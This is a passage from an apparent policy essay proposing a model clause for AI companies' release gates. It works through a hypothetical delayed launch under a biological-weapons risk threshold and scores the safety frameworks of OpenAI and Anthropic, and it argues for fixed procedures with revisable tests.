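> **10. Breach.** Starting or widening a covered use without approval is a breach, even if no harm follows. The company must stop that use within a day and publish an account of the breach within a week. Whoever authorized the use loses that year's bonus. The company deposits 1% of its annual revenue in advance with an independent trustee. If the evaluator certifies that an executive knowingly authorized the breach, the trustee gives the deposit to a charity that neither the company nor the evaluator controls.

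Without a penalty, the rest of the clause depends on the company's goodwill. The deposit ties up a lot of money, and the company may challenge the evaluator's finding in court.

### A difficult launch

The hypothetical firm earns $50 billion a year, and 5% of that revenue depends on a new model due out on 22 March 2027. Each week of delay costs the firm about $48 million. The model has reached a "high" warning score for biological weapons, so the gate is closed.

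Under Schedule B, the firm can open the gate by showing that the model raises novices' success rate by less than 10 percentage points on a harmless stand-in for making a weapon. It can also open the gate by showing that skilled testers get no usable answers from the protected model in 300 attempts.

On 1 March, three weeks before the launch, the firm gets the results of a trial with novices. Of the 20 who used the model, five completed the task. Of the 20 who used only the tools available in 2021, three did. The difference is 10 percentage points, with this margin of error:

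1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.25

The model's true effect could therefore be from a 15-point fall to a 35-point rise. A trial this small could never have opened the gate, because even if four people in each group had succeeded, the range would have reached 25 points. With equal results, the firm would have needed about 123 people in each group. With a published limit, the firm could have worked this out before it ran the trial.

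A larger trial would take months, so the firm turns to its safeguards. The table compares what happens to the launch under the model clause and under a framework that says only that the firm "may delay as appropriate".

| Date | Event | Under the model clause | Under "may delay as appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The novice trial gives an unclear result | The gate stays closed, and the officer tells the evaluator | The firm truthfully reports no statistically significant effect |
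| 8 March | Testers get 6 usable answers in 300 attempts | The safeguards fail, and engineers start to improve them | The firm truthfully reports that its safeguards stopped 98% of attempts |
| 10 March | A rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards | Nothing changes, because the rival has not published its weights | The firm has a new reason to hurry |
| 11 March | The chief executive asks to launch on time | The committee has no valid ground for an override | The chief executive decides that a delay is not appropriate |
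| 15 March | Executives propose to allow 6 usable answers in 300 | The new limit can't apply to this model before 13 June | Nobody needs an amendment |
| 22 March | Planned launch | The model stays on hold | The firm launches the model |
| 2 April | Testers get no usable answer in 300 new attempts | The firm has the evidence it needs | |
| 9 April | Decision | The chief executive, the officer and the committee approve | |
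| 12 April | Release | The firm launches three weeks late | |

The delay costs the firm about $144 million and gives it much better safeguards. If each attempt on the improved version independently had a 1% chance of producing a usable answer, the testers would have had only about a 5% chance of getting none in 300 attempts (0.99^300). But the model may never have been able to help a novice, in which case the delay prevented no attacks.

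Under the looser framework, the firm launches on time without breaking any rule, and everything it tells the public is true. A more careful chief executive could have used the same wording to delay the launch, so the outcome depends on who holds the job.

If the rival had published its weights, the chief executive would have had a better case. The evaluator would have tested whether those weights gave attackers the same help. If they had, the committee could have allowed the launch on 22 March, because holding back the firm's model would have protected hardly anyone.

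The chief executive could also ignore the clause and launch. The firm would gain $144 million but risk losing its $500 million deposit. If the evaluator had a 90% chance of certifying the breach, the expected loss would be $450 million, enough to deter a breach during a hold of up to about nine weeks. Deterring a breach during a longer hold would require a larger deposit, or a firm that feared the reaction of investors, customers and staff.

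The clause also depends heavily on the numbers in its schedules. If the firm had set its limit at 40 points instead of 10, the unclear result on 1 March would have counted as a pass.

### How the current frameworks score

The table scores OpenAI on its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, and Anthropic on version 3.4 of its policy. "Stated" means the company has committed to the substance of the provision. "Partly" means the commitment covers only some cases or leaves an important part to the company's discretion. The provisions on evidence and on the decision have two rows each, because a company can meet one half without the other.

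| Provision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Partly: frontier releases, significant internal agents and major changes such as publishing weights | Partly: Risk Reports cover public models and some internal ones, but the duty to delay covers only "highly capable" models |
| Trigger | Stated: thresholds with warning scores set in advance, though the final finding is a judgement | Partly: thresholds, but no tests set in advance |
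| Refusal when evidence is unclear | Partly: described as something OpenAI has done | Partly: a strong safety argument required only while Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model |
| Evidence required | Stated: one report on capabilities and one on safeguards | Partly: a Risk Report, but not for each release |
| Cut-off date | Absent | Partly: for Risk Reports only |
| Named decision-makers | Stated | Stated |
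| Veto before release | Absent: the advisory group only recommends | Partly: two people decide together, with no rule for disagreement |
| Limits on overrides | Partly: conditions for the competitor clause, but no list of grounds for rejecting the reviewers' advice | Partly: the board and the trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Trying again | Partly: the advisory group can propose conditions, and OpenAI reviews safeguards that seem to be failing | Partly: Risk Reports look back at some internal deployments in the light of new information |
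| Notice to an outside party | Absent: outside testing is at OpenAI's discretion | Partly: outside review of some Risk Reports |
| Waiting period for weaker rules | Absent: changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* may appear up to 30 days after the update | Absent: a new version may appear on the day it takes effect |
| Consequences of breach | Partly: investigation and "proportional corrective action" | Partly: the same, plus reports to the board |

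Anthropic has one row marked "Absent" and OpenAI has four, but that doesn't make Anthropic's gate stronger. Many of Anthropic's partial scores come from rules about Risk Reports, which don't delay a release, whereas OpenAI has at least promised not to deploy a model with a High capability until its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI would also score better on outside notice if the table included its agreements with embedded evaluators, which are separate from its frameworks.

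OpenAI could improve its score with little extra work. Its staff already choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold it must reach. If OpenAI published those thresholds before testing, outsiders could compare them with the results. Its rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* is a good opportunity to do so.

### Do rigid rules misfire when knowledge changes?

The main objection to a clause like this is that nobody knows enough to write it. A company may commit to a test that later proves useless, or require a safeguard that a better one later replaces. It must then hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one that happens to pass.

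Both companies have run into this problem. Anthropic stopped listing the controls that future models would need because it found such lists "overly rigid". According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI's new monitoring uses classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If OpenAI had decided in 2023 what monitoring to use in 2026, it would probably have chosen something worse.

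These are good reasons to keep tests and safeguards open to revision. They are much weaker reasons to leave the procedure open. A discovery about viruses or software may show that a test is out of date, but it won't show that a chief executive should decide alone or that a company should hide a failed test. A drafter should therefore fix the following:

- who decides, and whose refusal is final
- what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear
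- what the company publishes, and when
- whom it tells outside the company
- how long a weaker rule must wait.

The tests, warning scores, limits and safeguards belong in the schedules, where the company can update them as the science improves. To make the thresholds more durable, Ayobami suggests giving each risk level several examples of what a model at that level can do. Any unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence would also count, so experts could add new examples without redefining the level.

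If a company discovers while testing a safe model that a limit in Schedule B is far too strict, it may still have to wait the full 90 days, which would cost the hypothetical firm about $616 million. The company can avoid most of this risk by reviewing its schedules between launches, when a change affects no model under test.

The wait is probably worth that risk because it gives outsiders time to examine the company's reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation if a company gives no reasons. But the wait can't stop a determined company. The executives in the example could have released their model under the looser limit on 13 June, after three months of public criticism.

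A fixed procedure can also block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Silence counts as refusal, so the model would be blocked if the officer fell ill or the evaluator went out of business during a review. The company should name a deputy for the officer and a second evaluator in advance.

### What a company can adopt alone

A company's board needs no one else's permission to adopt the provisions on coverage, the trigger, the default, evidence, decisions and trying again, and it could do so at its next meeting. The board should also give the safety officer enough staff to do the work, since an officer without testers can only refuse or guess. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and the same idea would work here.

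Overrides, notice and the penalty for a breach all require an outside evaluator, and the penalty also requires a trustee. Private organisations can fill both roles. The evaluator must be willing to certify a breach by the company that gives it access, so the contract should prevent the company from ending that access during a dispute.

The waiting period is harder to adopt alone, because a board that creates one can abolish it. The draft covers changes to itself, but that is only the company's promise. The company could make it harder to break by writing the waiting period into its contracts with large customers or into the trustee's agreement. California's adherence duty may also help, since a company that used a weaker rule before the waiting period ended would apparently be breaking its published framework, though no court has yet decided such a case.

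A company can set the limits in Schedule B itself, but it has a strong interest in setting them too loosely. Ayobami points out that the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, so the stricter company would withhold the model while the other released it. Only a public body can require every company to use the same limits.

US bank regulation shows how such a body could set a common standard without dictating every method. Ayobami explains that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed their own scenarios to test whether they could survive a downturn. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, but banks could still estimate the effects with their own models. An AI regulator could likewise set the 10-point limit for help with biological weapons and let each company design its own trial.

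Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and which arguments are good enough. Until a public body does this, a company could ask its evaluator to propose the limits in Schedule B, and could publish its reasons whenever it chooses a looser limit than the evaluator proposed.
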